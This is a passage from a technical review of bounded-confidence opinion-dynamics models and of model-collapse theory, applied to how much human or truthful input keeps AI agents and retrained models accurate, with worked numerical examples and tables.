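Agents that are out of reach of any truth seeker stay where they are because nothing in the model moves them. Random noise does move them. Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, leave out the truth and add a random term to the original rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = (the average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε) + ξᵢ(t+1)

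The term ξᵢ is a random number with an average of zero, drawn separately for each agent in each round. If the result falls outside the scale from 0 to 1, the agent moves to the nearer end. The noise could represent free will or information from the media. An agent can't reject the noise because the rule adds it after applying the filter.

Continual noise prevents opinions from ever coinciding exactly, so the theorem concerns "quasi-consensus", in which the highest and lowest opinions come within ε of each other and stay within that distance. If the noise never exceeds ε/2 in either direction, the group reaches quasi-consensus in finite time with probability 1, from any starting opinions. If ε is at most 1/3 and the noise sometimes exceeds ε/2 in both directions, the agreement never lasts, again with probability 1.

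Weak noise cannot break up an agreement. When all opinions lie within ε of each other, every agent computes the same average, so their next opinions differ only by their noise terms. If no noise term exceeds ε/2, any two agents end up at most ε apart and still influence each other. Stronger noise will sooner or later push one agent up by more than ε/2 and another down by more than ε/2 in the same round, leaving them too far apart to influence each other.

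Weak noise also brings separate camps together. The individual noise terms within a camp only partly cancel in the average, so the whole camp drifts a little each round. Two drifting camps eventually come within ε of each other, and then averaging starts to pull them together. In the six-agent example without a truth seeker, the camps are 0.35 apart and must move 0.15 closer to come within ε. If the noise is spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02, the distance between them typically changes by about 0.009 per round, and a random walk with steps of that size covers 0.15 in a few hundred rounds. With noise a tenth as strong, it takes about a hundred times as long.

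*Noise-induced synchronization of Hegselmann-Krause dynamics in full space* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2017) extended the theorem to a scale without ends, where the noise may also have a constant bias. The critical value for the total width of the noise range is then ε. In one simulation, 20 agents started at random points between 0 and 50 with a radius of 5. Without noise, they formed four clusters. With noise spread evenly between −2 and 2.1, a width of 4.1, the clusters merged into one. In another run, noise between −3 and 3.5, a width of 6.5, separated ten agents that had all started at 0.

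"In finite time" is a very weak guarantee here as well. The 2015 proof relies on a lucky run of rounds in which the noise pushes every low opinion up and every high opinion down. One of that paper's simulations has 20 agents, a radius of 0.2 and noise of up to 0.02. If each push has to be at least 0.01, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁹⁴ for a lucky run of 41 rounds. That is enough to prove the theorem, because a group with unlimited time has unlimited attempts. In the simulation, the three clusters merged much sooner, through ordinary drift.

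### Agreement without truth

Neither the noise nor the averaging depends on h, so there is no reason to expect the merged group to be right. Su, Chen and Hong prove that the agreed opinion wanders over the entire range from 0 to 1 and touches both ends infinitely often, so it passes the truth many times and leaves it each time. For 20 agents with noise of up to 0.02, the agreed opinion typically moves by about 0.1 in 1,500 rounds.

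Biased noise moves the agents in one direction on average. The noise in the four-cluster simulation averages 0.05, so the merged group moves up by about 5 units, its confidence radius, every hundred rounds. Because all the agents drift together, comparing them with each other would not reveal the drift.

Su and Yu show in *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) that when some agents are truth seekers, even a little noise brings the entire group close to the truth, including agents that would otherwise never get there. The noise moves these agents around until they are close enough for the truth seekers to influence them, and the truth seekers then keep the group near the truth. The noise also leaves a small permanent error. A lone truth seeker with α = 0.1 and noise of up to 0.02 would typically be about 0.03 from the truth.

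The same mathematics applies when the target is false. In *Robust Fragmentation Modeling of Hegselmann-Krause-Type Dynamics*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2017) call the target a "prejudice", which can be any number. If all the agents that are pulled toward a prejudice share the same one, weak noise gathers the whole group near it. With weak enough noise, the group also gathers around a single stubborn opinion, even if only agents with nearby opinions take it into account.

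Two different prejudices keep the group divided, however long the noise lasts. Suppose ε = 0.1, the noise never exceeds 0.01, and half the agents are pulled towards 0.3 and the other half towards 0.7, both with strength α = 0.5. By the paper's theorem, each half ends up within 0.02 of its own target. If the pull comes from people from two schools of thought, noise will not bring the agents that follow them into agreement.

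Both kinds of input also narrow the range of opinions. Under the Funnel theorem, every opinion ends at h, even if the evidence would allow a range of views. Noise merges four separate views into one band no wider than the range of the noise. This convergence is good if it eliminates errors, but it can also eliminate hypotheses that nobody has ruled out.

### What could supply the pull for an AI agent

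A source of input could play the role of α only if it affected the agent's belief no matter how much the two disagreed, kept its weight as the agent grew more confident, and pointed to the truth. The results of actions come closest. If an agent believes that its code works and a test fails, the failure does not depend on what the agent has been reading. But the agent may choose which tests to run, and it decides what to write in its notes about a failure. For many questions, such as the long-term effects of caffeine, it has no test to run.

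Human reports could fill some of the gap if the software showed them to the agent in every cycle, without first searching or ranking them. The agent would then always receive the reports, but the language model could still discount them. The theorems would also guarantee only that the agent comes to agree with the people, whether or not they are right. Training gives a model tendencies that persist across sessions, but these also reflect the training data, not necessarily the truth.

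Noise is easier to supply. The software could add randomly chosen documents to what the agent reads, much as the memory system by Wu and colleagues sometimes retrieves entries with no track record. These documents would correspond to the noise in the theorem only if they changed the agent's belief. The agent might instead dismiss a random document as irrelevant, just as it ignores opinions outside the radius.

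Even with an ideal source, the claim that any positive α is enough describes only the limit after infinitely many rounds. Suppose a single agent starts 0.3 from the truth, updates its belief once a day and needs to get within 0.05 of it. This takes 18 days with α = 0.1 but almost five years with α = 0.001. The claim also assumes that the rest of the agent's material is unbiased. If that material had a steady bias like the caffeine agent's, the error would level off above zero.

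The truth may also change in the meantime. If it moves a distance v in the same direction every day, a single agent ends up trailing it by v/α. For v = 0.001, the lag is 0.01 when α = 0.1, but it grows towards 1, the full length of the scale, when α = 0.001.

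## Sources the agent can ignore: stubborn groups and rival media

A pull toward the truth, or random noise, can affect an agent whatever it currently believes. People who write to an AI agent usually have no guarantee of influencing it, because the agent can skip their messages or turn to a source it prefers. The models represent these people as stubborn agents, who have influence only while the filter lets them through. Under these conditions, more human input sometimes persuades fewer agents than less input would.

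### Fifty agents and a group that never moves

*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) adds a stubborn group to the Hegselmann–Krause model. Fifty ordinary agents follow the usual rule with radius ε. The "radicals" all hold the opinion R = 0.9 and have a radius of zero, so their opinion never changes. An ordinary agent counts each radical like any other agent if 0.9 is within ε of its own opinion. A single charismatic leader who counts m times has the same effect as m radicals.

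Hegselmann raised ε from 0.01 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01 and the size of the group from 1 to 50. For each of the 2,500 combinations, Hegselmann ran a simulation until opinions had almost stopped changing, then counted the ordinary agents that had ended up at 0.9.

For some values of ε, the number of followers falls slowly but steadily as the group of radicals grows. For others, a small group of radicals wins no followers, but above a certain size it suddenly wins all fifty. If the group keeps growing, it loses some of them again.

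Hegselmann and Krause extended this work in 2015 and pointed out that the fixed opinion need not be extreme. It can also represent a campaign that repeats one message with a given intensity, or the truth, if the truth influences only agents whose opinions are already near it. In their earlier truth-seeker model, by contrast, the truth influences agents at any distance.

### How a larger group loses followers

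In a small example of this, four AI agents read each other's posts and follow the same rule with ε = 0.2. Three start at 0.60 and the fourth at 0.75. A group of m people hold the opinion 0.90 and never change it. At first, only the fourth agent is close enough to the people to take their opinion into account.

In round 1, the three agents average their own opinions with the fourth agent's and move to 0.6375. The fourth agent also includes the people's opinions in its average, which moves it to (2.55 + 0.9m)/(4 + m), and the outcome depends on this value.

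| People at 0.90 | Fourth agent after round 1 | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | All four agents settle at 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.725 | All four reach 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.834 | All four reach 0.90 |
| 13 | 0.838 | The fourth reaches 0.90, the others stay at 0.64 |

The three agents outweigh a single person. The fourth agent moves down to 0.690, 0.21 away from the person, and ignores that person from then on.

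With two people, the fourth agent stays within 0.2 of both the people and the other three agents. It moves up a little each round, and the other three follow. After five rounds, those three have reached 0.71 and begin to take the people into account too.

Thirteen people pull the fourth agent up so fast that after one round it is just over 0.2 from the other three agents. This breaks the only link between those three and the people, and the three never move again. Thirteen people already make up more than three quarters of all participants, and even a thousand would have no more effect.

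The thirteen people could still have won over all four agents by starting more gently. Suppose only two of them post in the first round and the other eleven join in the second. The fourth agent is then at 0.843, close enough to the other three at 0.659 that one round later those three are within reach of the people. Almost the same total human input now brings all four agents to 0.90.

Adding one person with a view in between would also help. Suppose a fourteenth person, who sincerely believes 0.75, posts alongside the thirteen from the beginning. This person is within range of all four agents and draws the three upward while the fourth is moving away from them. After two rounds the three are at 0.71, close enough to take the thirteen into account. All four agents end at 0.889, slightly short of 0.90 because they still take the fourteenth person's view into account.

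Grünter and colleagues' policy of placing each recommendation a step ahead of the agent's belief relies on the same effect. Their policy requires someone to produce these intermediate positions, but a group of people who really disagree may already hold them. An operator who selects only the most accurate human sources could therefore remove the ones that would still influence the agent.

### Openness that shrinks on contact

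Hegselmann also tried a version in which agents average their confidence radii along with their opinions. The radicals have a radius of zero, which pulls down the radius of any ordinary agent that takes their opinion into account. That agent can then pass the lower value on to others. This is meant to reflect the observation that people become less open-minded as they radicalise.

This usually works against the radicals, because agents close their minds before they reach the radical position and then ignore the radicals too. The sudden switch to fifty followers now requires a much larger starting radius.

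In the example with two people, the fourth agent's radius falls to 0.133 in round 1, the average of four values of 0.2 and two zeros. The agent then stops taking the people into account because they are 0.175 away. All four agents settle at 0.66, whereas with a constant radius they would have reached 0.90.

With a larger group, the fourth agent would stop closer to the people but would still ignore them. If the group has m people, the agent's distance from them after round 1 is 1.05/(4 + m) and its radius is 0.8/(4 + m). Both shrink in the same proportion as m grows, so the distance always exceeds the radius.

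It is unclear whether AI agents pick up openness from their sources in this way. If they do, human correctors who never concede anything could teach an agent to ignore them, even when the correctors are right.

### How far to trust the result

Hegselmann ran each combination only once, always from the same evenly spaced starting opinions, with agent i at i/(n + 1). This spacing is what random starting opinions look like on average, but it may hide effects of the uneven clumps in any single random draw. Hegselmann also left open whether the results depend on the ratio of radicals to ordinary agents or on their absolute numbers. In the four-agent example, only the ratio matters, because copying every participant ten times leaves all the averages unchanged.

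*Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) reports that as ε increases, this model's behaviour changes in ways that are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", a crucial feature missed by the original 2002 analysis, which had suggested smooth change. Relying on a single run is therefore risky, because a result at ε = 0.20 may be a poor guide to what happens at ε = 0.21.

The loss of followers nevertheless appears in other simulations with random starting opinions. In *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, Pineda and Buendía (2014) gave 1,000 agents a single media source with the fixed opinion 1. At each step, a randomly chosen agent compares its opinion with the source's with probability m, and otherwise with another agent's. It moves halfway toward that opinion if the two differ by less than its radius. Half the agents have one radius and half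 another. For each setting, they counted how many of 100 runs ended with more than half the agents at the source's opinion.

At radii of about 0.25 and 0.45, a source that supplied 10% of the encounters won a majority more often than one that supplied 60%. Pineda and Buendía attribute this, as in the four-agent example, to agents near the strong source joining it so quickly that the population breaks up early.

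When m = 1, the agents listen only to the source, and it persuades exactly those that started within range. Their fraction equals the average of the two radii, which is 35% for radii of 0.25 and 0.45. The source can win over agents who are too far away to accept its message directly only if other agents pass the message on, and at m = 1 the agents don't talk to each other.

The effect does not always occur. When the radii are small, agents approach the source slowly enough to influence others on the way, and a stronger source wins more followers. When all agents have similar radii of moderate size, the source often fails however strong it is, because the agents agree among themselves on some other opinion. In a version with group averaging, as in the Hegselmann–Krause model, a source with 60% of the encounters did even worse and rarely won a majority.

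A sharp cut-off isn't essential either. Brooks, Chodrow and Porter (2022), in *Emergence of Polarization in a Sigmoidal Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics*, replace it with a smooth curve in which an opinion at distance d has the weight

w(d) = 1/(1 + exp(γ(d² − δ)))

Here δ sets the distance at which the weight falls to one half, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The pull of a source is its weight multiplied by its distance. With γ = 100 and δ = 0.04, which puts the halfway point at a distance of 0.2, the pull is 0.095 at a distance of 0.1, peaks at about 0.129 near 0.16, and drops to 0.002 at 0.3. The pull is small for a source that repeats what the agent already believes because the distance is small, and for one that is too far away because the weight is almost zero. Brooks and colleagues also cite earlier simulations by Brooks and Porter in which the number of followers first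 rose and then fell, or the reverse, as the number of stubborn agents changed.

This all assumes that some of the material an AI agent reads can relay human views. Posts by other agents and notes that the agent revises can do this. But if a single agent reads only fixed articles and human reports, it has no such intermediaries, and the only people who can influence it are those within its radius.

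### The 10% rule and what it assumes

The popular claim that a committed minority of about 10% can convert a whole population comes from a different model. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a population in which each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its own. A share p of the agents are committed to A and never change, and everyone else starts with B.

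In a very large population where anyone can talk to anyone, the critical share is about 9.8%. Just below it, the population can get stuck with about 65% still holding only B, while just above it A takes over completely.

A finite population always reaches consensus on A eventually, but the 9.8% threshold affects how long this takes. Below 9.8%, the time to consensus grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. Above 9.8%, it grows logarithmically, so each doubling adds about the same amount of time.

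The figure does not apply to agents that filter opinions, because no listener in this model refuses an opinion. An agent that holds only B adds A to its repertoire the first time it hears A. But under bounded confidence, an opinion too far from the agent's own has no effect, however often the agent hears it. If all four agents in the earlier example had started at 0.60, no number of people at 0.90 would have moved any of them.

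The two-opinion model also has no intermediate positions, so an agent can't move so fast that it separates from its neighbours. A larger committed share therefore never does worse than a smaller one. In the four-agent example, by contrast, people won no agents when they made up 20% of the participants, all four at 33%, and only one at 76%. With plain averaging and no filter, a single stubborn agent that reaches everyone eventually wins them all, so any share above zero is enough.

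The threshold varies even among models with two opinions. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), some agents communicated more than others. About a tenth as many committed agents were enough if they were very active, while divisions between communities made it harder for them to succeed. The number of human reviewers on a platform is therefore a poor measure of human input unless we also know how often agents encounter what the reviewers write.

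### Two sources to choose between

So far the people or the media have held one position. An AI agent with web search can usually find sources on both sides of a question, but access to both may not keep its beliefs balanced. In *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, Zheng and Porter (2026) studied what happens when every agent can always hear both sides but prefers the one it agrees with.

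In their model, opinions run from −1 to 1, and two media sources have the fixed opinions M and −M. At each step a randomly chosen agent turns to one of the sources with probability p_M = 0.1. Otherwise it meets another agent, and the two meet in the middle if their opinions differ by less than ε. The sources have no such limit. If an agent with opinion x turns to a source, it chooses the positive one with probability

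p₊(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), with β = 5

and moves halfway toward whichever it has chosen. An agent at 0 chooses each source half the time. At 0.2 it chooses the positive source 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 92% of the time.

Below a critical confidence bound, the agents split into two main clusters, one on each side. Above it, they form one main cluster near the centre, and if M exceeds 0.4, the whole cluster then begins to drift toward one of the sources. The critical bound depends on M. For M = 0.5 it is about 0.5, which corresponds to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

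To explain the drift, Zheng and Porter treat the cluster as a single agent with opinion x and derive the equation

dx/dt = (p_M/4) · [M·tanh(5x/2) − x]

The term M·tanh(5x/2) is the average opinion of the sources that an agent at x chooses. The cluster moves toward this average and stops when its own opinion equals it, so the agent's reading as a whole then confirms what it already believes.

The centre is one such fixed point, because an agent at 0 reads both sides equally, but it is unstable when M is above 0.4. If chance moves the cluster slightly to one side, its agents start to read more from that side's source, and the average of what they read shifts further than the cluster has. Solving x = M·tanh(5x/2) gives the resting points.

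| Position of the two sources | Where the cluster comes to rest |
|---|---|
| ±0.40 | 0 |
| ±0.45 | ±0.25 |
| ±0.50 | ±0.36 |
| ±0.65 | ±0.58 |
| ±1.00 | ±0.99 |

Chance decides which side it is. The sources mirror each other exactly, and nothing in the starting conditions favours either of them.

More extreme sources also speed up the drift. Near the centre, a cluster moves away six times as fast with sources at ±1 as with sources at ±0.5. In the simulations, larger populations approached their resting point sooner. Once there was a single cluster, ε seemed to affect neither its path nor its resting point.

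The amount of media input, p_M, only multiplies the bracketed part of the equation, so doubling it doubles the speed of the drift and leaves the resting point unchanged. In the calculation for the caffeine agent, a larger outside share always reduced the error, because that input came from h whatever the agent believed. Here the agent chooses which outside source to read, and reading more takes it to the same one-sided position sooner.

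The resting point does change with how strongly agents prefer the agreeable source. For other values of β, the drift starts when M exceeds 2/β, so with β = 2 even sources at ±1 would not cause it. An agent may have little control over its own preference, but the software around it could remove some of its choices between sources.

Suppose that in a fraction q of the agent's turns to the media, the software picks one of the two sources at random. These turns average out to 0, so the average of what the agent reads becomes (1 − q)·M·tanh(βx/2). The centre is then the only resting point if

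q ≥ 1 − 2/(βM)

With β = 5, this gives a fraction of one fifth for sources at ±0.5 and three fifths for sources at ±1. Since agents turn to the media in 10% of their steps, the random choices make up 2% and 6% of all steps. They would also bring back a cluster that had already drifted, because in this model a source can influence agents at any distance. The return would be very slow right at the threshold, so a larger fraction would be better in practice.

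The centre is the midpoint between the two sources, and the truth could be anywhere. If the sources were at 1 and −1 and the truth were at 0.8, the random choices would move the cluster away from the truth.

Tests for such effects would also need to run for a long time. In one simulation with ε = 0.65 and M = 0.65, the main cluster drifted toward the positive source and stopped after about 3 million steps. A second large cluster appeared on the opposite side after about 10 million steps and was still growing when the simulation ended at 50 million.

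The update rule suggests that the second cluster forms from agents that pick the negative source twice in quick succession. An agent at the resting point of 0.58 picks that source in about 5% of its turns to the media. One such turn takes it to about −0.03, still within reach of the first cluster. A second soon after takes it to −0.34, where it no longer influences or follows the others. Such pairs are rare, and a single turn to the positive source can bring the agent back within reach, which may be why the second cluster took so long to appear.

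The equation is an approximation. Simulated clusters of 10,000 agents lagged behind the path Zheng and Porter calculated from it, and several of their plots show one run per setting. They also note that some empirical studies found that polarised media affect whole populations less than people commonly assume. For an AI agent, the quantity to measure would be β, which is how much agreeing with a source raises the agent's chance of opening it.

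### Helpers and manipulators

None of these rules depends on a source's accuracy or aims. The people at 0.90 in the four-agent example might be correcting an error the agents share or spreading one. Two patient manipulators would convert all four agents just as two patient experts would, and a monitor that looked for large coordinated groups would miss the manipulators.

Douven and Hegselmann put helpful and harmful agents into the same community in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (2021). Some agents are pulled toward the truth, some hold to an opinion dogmatically, and some make no effort to find the truth themselves. Douven and Hegselmann distinguish misinformation campaigns, which promote falsehoods, from disinformation campaigns, which undermine belief in truths.

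A disinformation campaign could exploit the loss of followers. Suppose 0.90 is true and two people are about to bring all four agents to it. Adding eleven loud supporters of 0.90 in the first round would leave three of the agents at 0.64, so the campaign wouldn't have to argue for anything false.

Douven and Hegselmann also let agents adjust how close an opinion must be before they consider it, as a possible defence against such campaigns. Agents that consider only closer opinions ignore distant experts as well as distant manipulators. Hegselmann's version with shrinking openness produces fewer radicals, but for the same reason it would also produce fewer corrected agents. Truth seekers avoid this trade-off because the truth influences them however far it is from their current opinion.

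When a helpful group and a manipulative group are both within an agent's radius, the larger group has more influence. An agent with ε = 0.2 that hears five people at 0.60 and fifteen fake accounts at 0.75 settles at their weighted average, 0.71. Averaging gives a fake account the same weight as a person, so the operator has to find out which sources are people before the agent reads them.

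## Models retrained on their own output: how much fresh human data is enough?

Developers who train language models on web text also have trouble telling human sources from artificial ones, because earlier models wrote some of that text. If each new model learns from the previous one's output, errors can build up over generations, which researchers call model collapse. The loop resembles an agent rereading its own notes, except that training changes the model itself. Several papers from 2026 examine how much fresh human data keeps such a loop stable. Their answers range from a human share that shrinks to zero, to many times as much human data as generated data.

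### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case is a "model" consisting of a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, defined by its mean and variance. In each round, the current curve produces n random samples, and a new curve with their mean and variance replaces the old one.

The variance shrinks because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve that produced them. Measured around their own mean, n samples have on average only (n − 1)/n of the curve's variance, and this loss recurs in every round.

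| Samples per round | Average variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

The expected squared distance between the current mean and the original mean always equals the average variance lost so far. With 10 samples per round, the curve soon narrows to a spike about one original standard deviation away from the original mean.

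Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction to the variance estimate, does not prevent the collapse. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 unless the number of samples per round grows faster than linearly. The corrected estimate is right on average, but its errors multiply over the rounds. If one round raises the variance by half and the next lowers it by half, 75% of the original variance is left. With 10 samples per round, typically 32% is left after ten rounds.

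Early experiments found the same pattern in real models. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" in 2023 and 2024 and showed that rare patterns disappear first. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list the three sources of error identified at the time: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. They still call collapse inevitable without real data, but other work from 2024 had already shown that it depends largely on whether developers discard the old data.

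If each round refits the bell curve to a pool of all the samples so far, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, and the variance it removes falls as 1/i². Even with 10 samples per round and no new real data, 84% of the original variance survives on average by Ott's formula, however many rounds follow.

Variance can also be the wrong thing to watch. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, as the last row of the table suggests. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures, starting from up to 32,768 real ones. Within several rounds, the generator could only copy its training images. Its pictures formed many small clusters, though their overall spread stayed fairly stable. Choosing a more varied subset of images for each round slowed the decline.

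### A share that can shrink to nothing

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a Gaussian model that is first fitted to a batch of real samples, then refitted to all samples collected so far as new batches arrive. On average, a share p of each new batch is real, and the current model generates the rest. The samples are not labeled as real or generated, so training treats them alike.

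They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

Here pₜ is the share of real data in batch t, and wₜ is that batch's share of the pool. Their product is the share of fresh real information added in that round. A series is "non-summable" if its sum is infinite.

The reason is easiest to see for the mean. On average, the generated part of a batch repeats the model's current error and the real part has no error. Adding the batch therefore multiplies the error by 1 − pₜwₜ. Over infinitely many batches, the product of these factors tends to zero only if the sum of the terms pₜwₜ is infinite.

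With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even one sample in a million. The share may even fall towards zero, but only very gradually. It can fall like 1/ln t, which is still 14% after 1,000 rounds and 7% after a million, but not like 1/√t, which is 3% and 0.1% at the same points.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If a fixed share p of each batch is real, the squared error left over from early rounds falls like 1/t²ᵖ, while ordinary sampling error falls like 1/t. When p is above one half, sampling error falls more slowly, so the pool is as good as real data up to a constant factor. When p is below one half, the error from early rounds falls more slowly and dominates.

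| Real share of each batch | Growth of the pool needed to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 times |
| 30% | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 5% | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | about 10¹⁵ times |

The squared error can rise before it falls. Turgeman and Tirer give an example that starts with 20 real samples and adds batches of 10. When 10% of each batch is real, the error first rises by 25%, and when 1% is real, it first rises by 62%.

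The theory partly matched their tests on an image generator. Image quality improved over the starting point with every share of real data they tried, and never improved without new real data. But when generated images made up a large share of the data, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theorem does not predict.

These results depend on keeping the old data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 analysis of image-generation methods, each round of training uses only a new mixture of fresh and generated samples. The distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh data but kept spreading out with 10%, so collapse can mean too much spread as well as too little.

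### Why another analysis asks for more

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that a stable loop takes more human data than earlier work implied. Their model chooses from a list of n possible outputs, and its data also accumulate. It receives μ human samples for every generated one, so the human share is μ/(1 + μ). In the long run, its output probabilities θ follow the equation

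dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

The human probabilities are θ₀, and ε is the error made in training. The function τ describes sampling at a "temperature" T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely.

Marchi and colleagues prove that the model settles near an equilibrium if μ is above a threshold, which rises steeply when some outputs are rare. For ten equally likely outputs, T = 1 and no training error, their formula gives a threshold of more than 200 human samples per generated one. But in that case τ(θ) equals θ, so the equation reduces to dθ/dt = μ(θ₀ − θ), and the model reaches the human distribution for any μ above zero. The threshold is therefore sufficient, but the true minimum can be far lower. In this special case the equation agrees with Turgeman and Tirer.

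At other temperatures, a small share of human data is too little. Suppose 60% of people give answer A and 40% give answer B, and the developer samples at T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling. A model that starts from the human distribution and trains on 90% human data settles at 61% for answer A. With 50% human data it settles at 75%, and with 10% at 96%. Like the caffeine agent's bias, the temperature shifts the model in the same direction every time, so the required share depends on how much error is tolerable.

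The two analyses also measure error differently. Earlier work by Gharesifard and Tabuada used ordinary Euclidean distance, which becomes uninformative when there are many outputs. If people use only one half of 10,000 outputs and the model only the other half, all with equal probability, the Euclidean distance between them is just 0.02. The Fisher–Rao distance,

d(θ, θ₀) = arccos(√(θ₁θ₀₁) + … + √(θₙθ₀ₙ)),

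takes its maximum value of π/2 in this case. By Marchi and colleagues' bounds, bringing this distance down to the order of 1/n takes a human-to-generated ratio that grows slightly faster than n²·⁵. The Euclidean bound suggested that growth in proportion to n would do. Both figures come from upper bounds on the error, so neither is a proven minimum, but the stricter measure suits anyone who cares about rare views.

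*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses a third definition of success. Under this definition, a model collapses if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on equally many real samples grows without limit. By that standard, Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian collapses whenever half or more of each batch is generated. With 10% real data, for example, it still converges to the truth, but its squared error falls like 1/N⁰·², where N is the size of the pool, compared with 1/N for an all-real pool.

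| | Turgeman and Tirer | Marchi and colleagues | Wu, Zhou and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | Kept | Kept | Replaced in the basic set-up |
| Model | Gaussian | Choice from a list | Regression and similar methods |
| Distortion in generated data | None beyond sampling error | Temperature and training error | None beyond sampling error |
| Success | Error goes to zero | Output stays near an equilibrium | Error stays comparable to that of all-real training |

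The results therefore don't contradict each other. A tiny human share is enough if generated data has no steady bias, nobody deletes old data and time is unlimited. If any of these conditions fails, the amount of human data matters.

### When someone selects the output

In practice, people and software choose which outputs to keep. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

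Suppose the model produces many candidates, and a person or a reward model (a program that scores outputs) picks one to train on. Outputs with a higher score r win more often, and the next model's probabilities are

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ / (the average of eʳ under pₜ)

If two kinds of answer start out equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, its odds grow by a factor of 1.105 per round. It makes up 73% of the output after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50. The average score rises the whole time, although the answers that disappear were almost as good. Drawing more samples wouldn't prevent this narrowing, because sampling error doesn't cause it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues first analysed this kind of retraining in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024).

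Fresh human data limits this drift. If people give both answers equally often, and their unselected answers make up 1% of each round's data, the favoured answer settles at 95% of the model's answers. With 5% human data it settles at 80%, and with 10% at 69%.

Selecting outputs by more than one standard can also preserve some breadth. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), two scores alternate at random as the basis for selection. If the outputs that do best on one score do badly on the other, the model keeps both groups, roughly in proportion to how often each score is used. When the scores are used equally often and the score gap is 3 points, each group ends up with between 47% and 53% of the output. This takes no new human data, but everything outside the two groups still disappears, and people who only select outputs can't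 bring back a view that the model has stopped producing.

The model may also change the selectors' preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which preferences move towards the model's average output after each round. Without fresh data, any single output can become the only one the model produces, if the model already produces it often enough and the selectors already prefer it strongly enough. With enough fixed "reference" data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point.

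The paper's bound allows one round of selection at moderate strength (τ = 1) to magnify the difference between two models up to 139 times. A guarantee based on this bound alone again requires more than 99% reference data, though much less may be enough in practice.

Hostile selection, in which people deliberately pick misleading outputs, is harder to correct. In the image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to defend against it.

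### Who has to receive the real data

When several models train on each other's output, it also matters which of them get real data. Wu, Zhou and Su draw the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. The stable sources are real data and any model that never updates. A model collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or indirectly, from a model that is cut off in this way. All other models avoid collapse, even those that train entirely on generated data.

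A model trained mostly on real data can still build up unlimited error from one bad source. For example, if three models learn only from each other, they have no outside data to correct them, and their error grows without limit. A fourth model that gets 90% real data and 10% from one of the three takes on a tenth of that model's error, which also grows without limit.

A single new connection can cause collapse. In another of their examples, model 1 never updates, and models 2 to 5 learn from it and from each other. Model 3 also receives real data, and no model collapses. If model 1 then starts to learn from model 2, those two form a closed loop without a stable source, and all five collapse. By the same criterion, moving the real data from model 3 to model 1 would prevent all five from collapsing.

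In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give every model its own real data and study when small errors die out. Their condition for this depends on how strongly each model amplifies errors and how much it learns from the others. One strongly amplifying loop is enough to violate this condition, even if the rest of the network is stable.

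Connections that spread corrections well also make models more alike. If all models learn equally from each other and reproduce their training mixture exactly, each model's distance from the group average shrinks to a fraction of its original size equal to the model's share of real data. With 50% real data, a quarter of the variance between models remains, and with 10%, only 1% remains. Weak links between communities preserve more of this variance. In tests with four image generators trained on different kinds of pictures, denser connections generally made the differences fade faster.

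### An agent with fixed weights

A self-curating agent usually runs on a language model whose weights (the numbers set in training) stay fixed. Such a model meets Wu, Zhou and Su's definition of a stable source. The agent can't narrow what the weights contain by rewriting its notes, however often it does so, and deleting the notes restores the starting point. A stable model can still be inaccurate, because errors learned in training remain. Human reports in memory can help the agent work around these errors but can't remove them from the weights.

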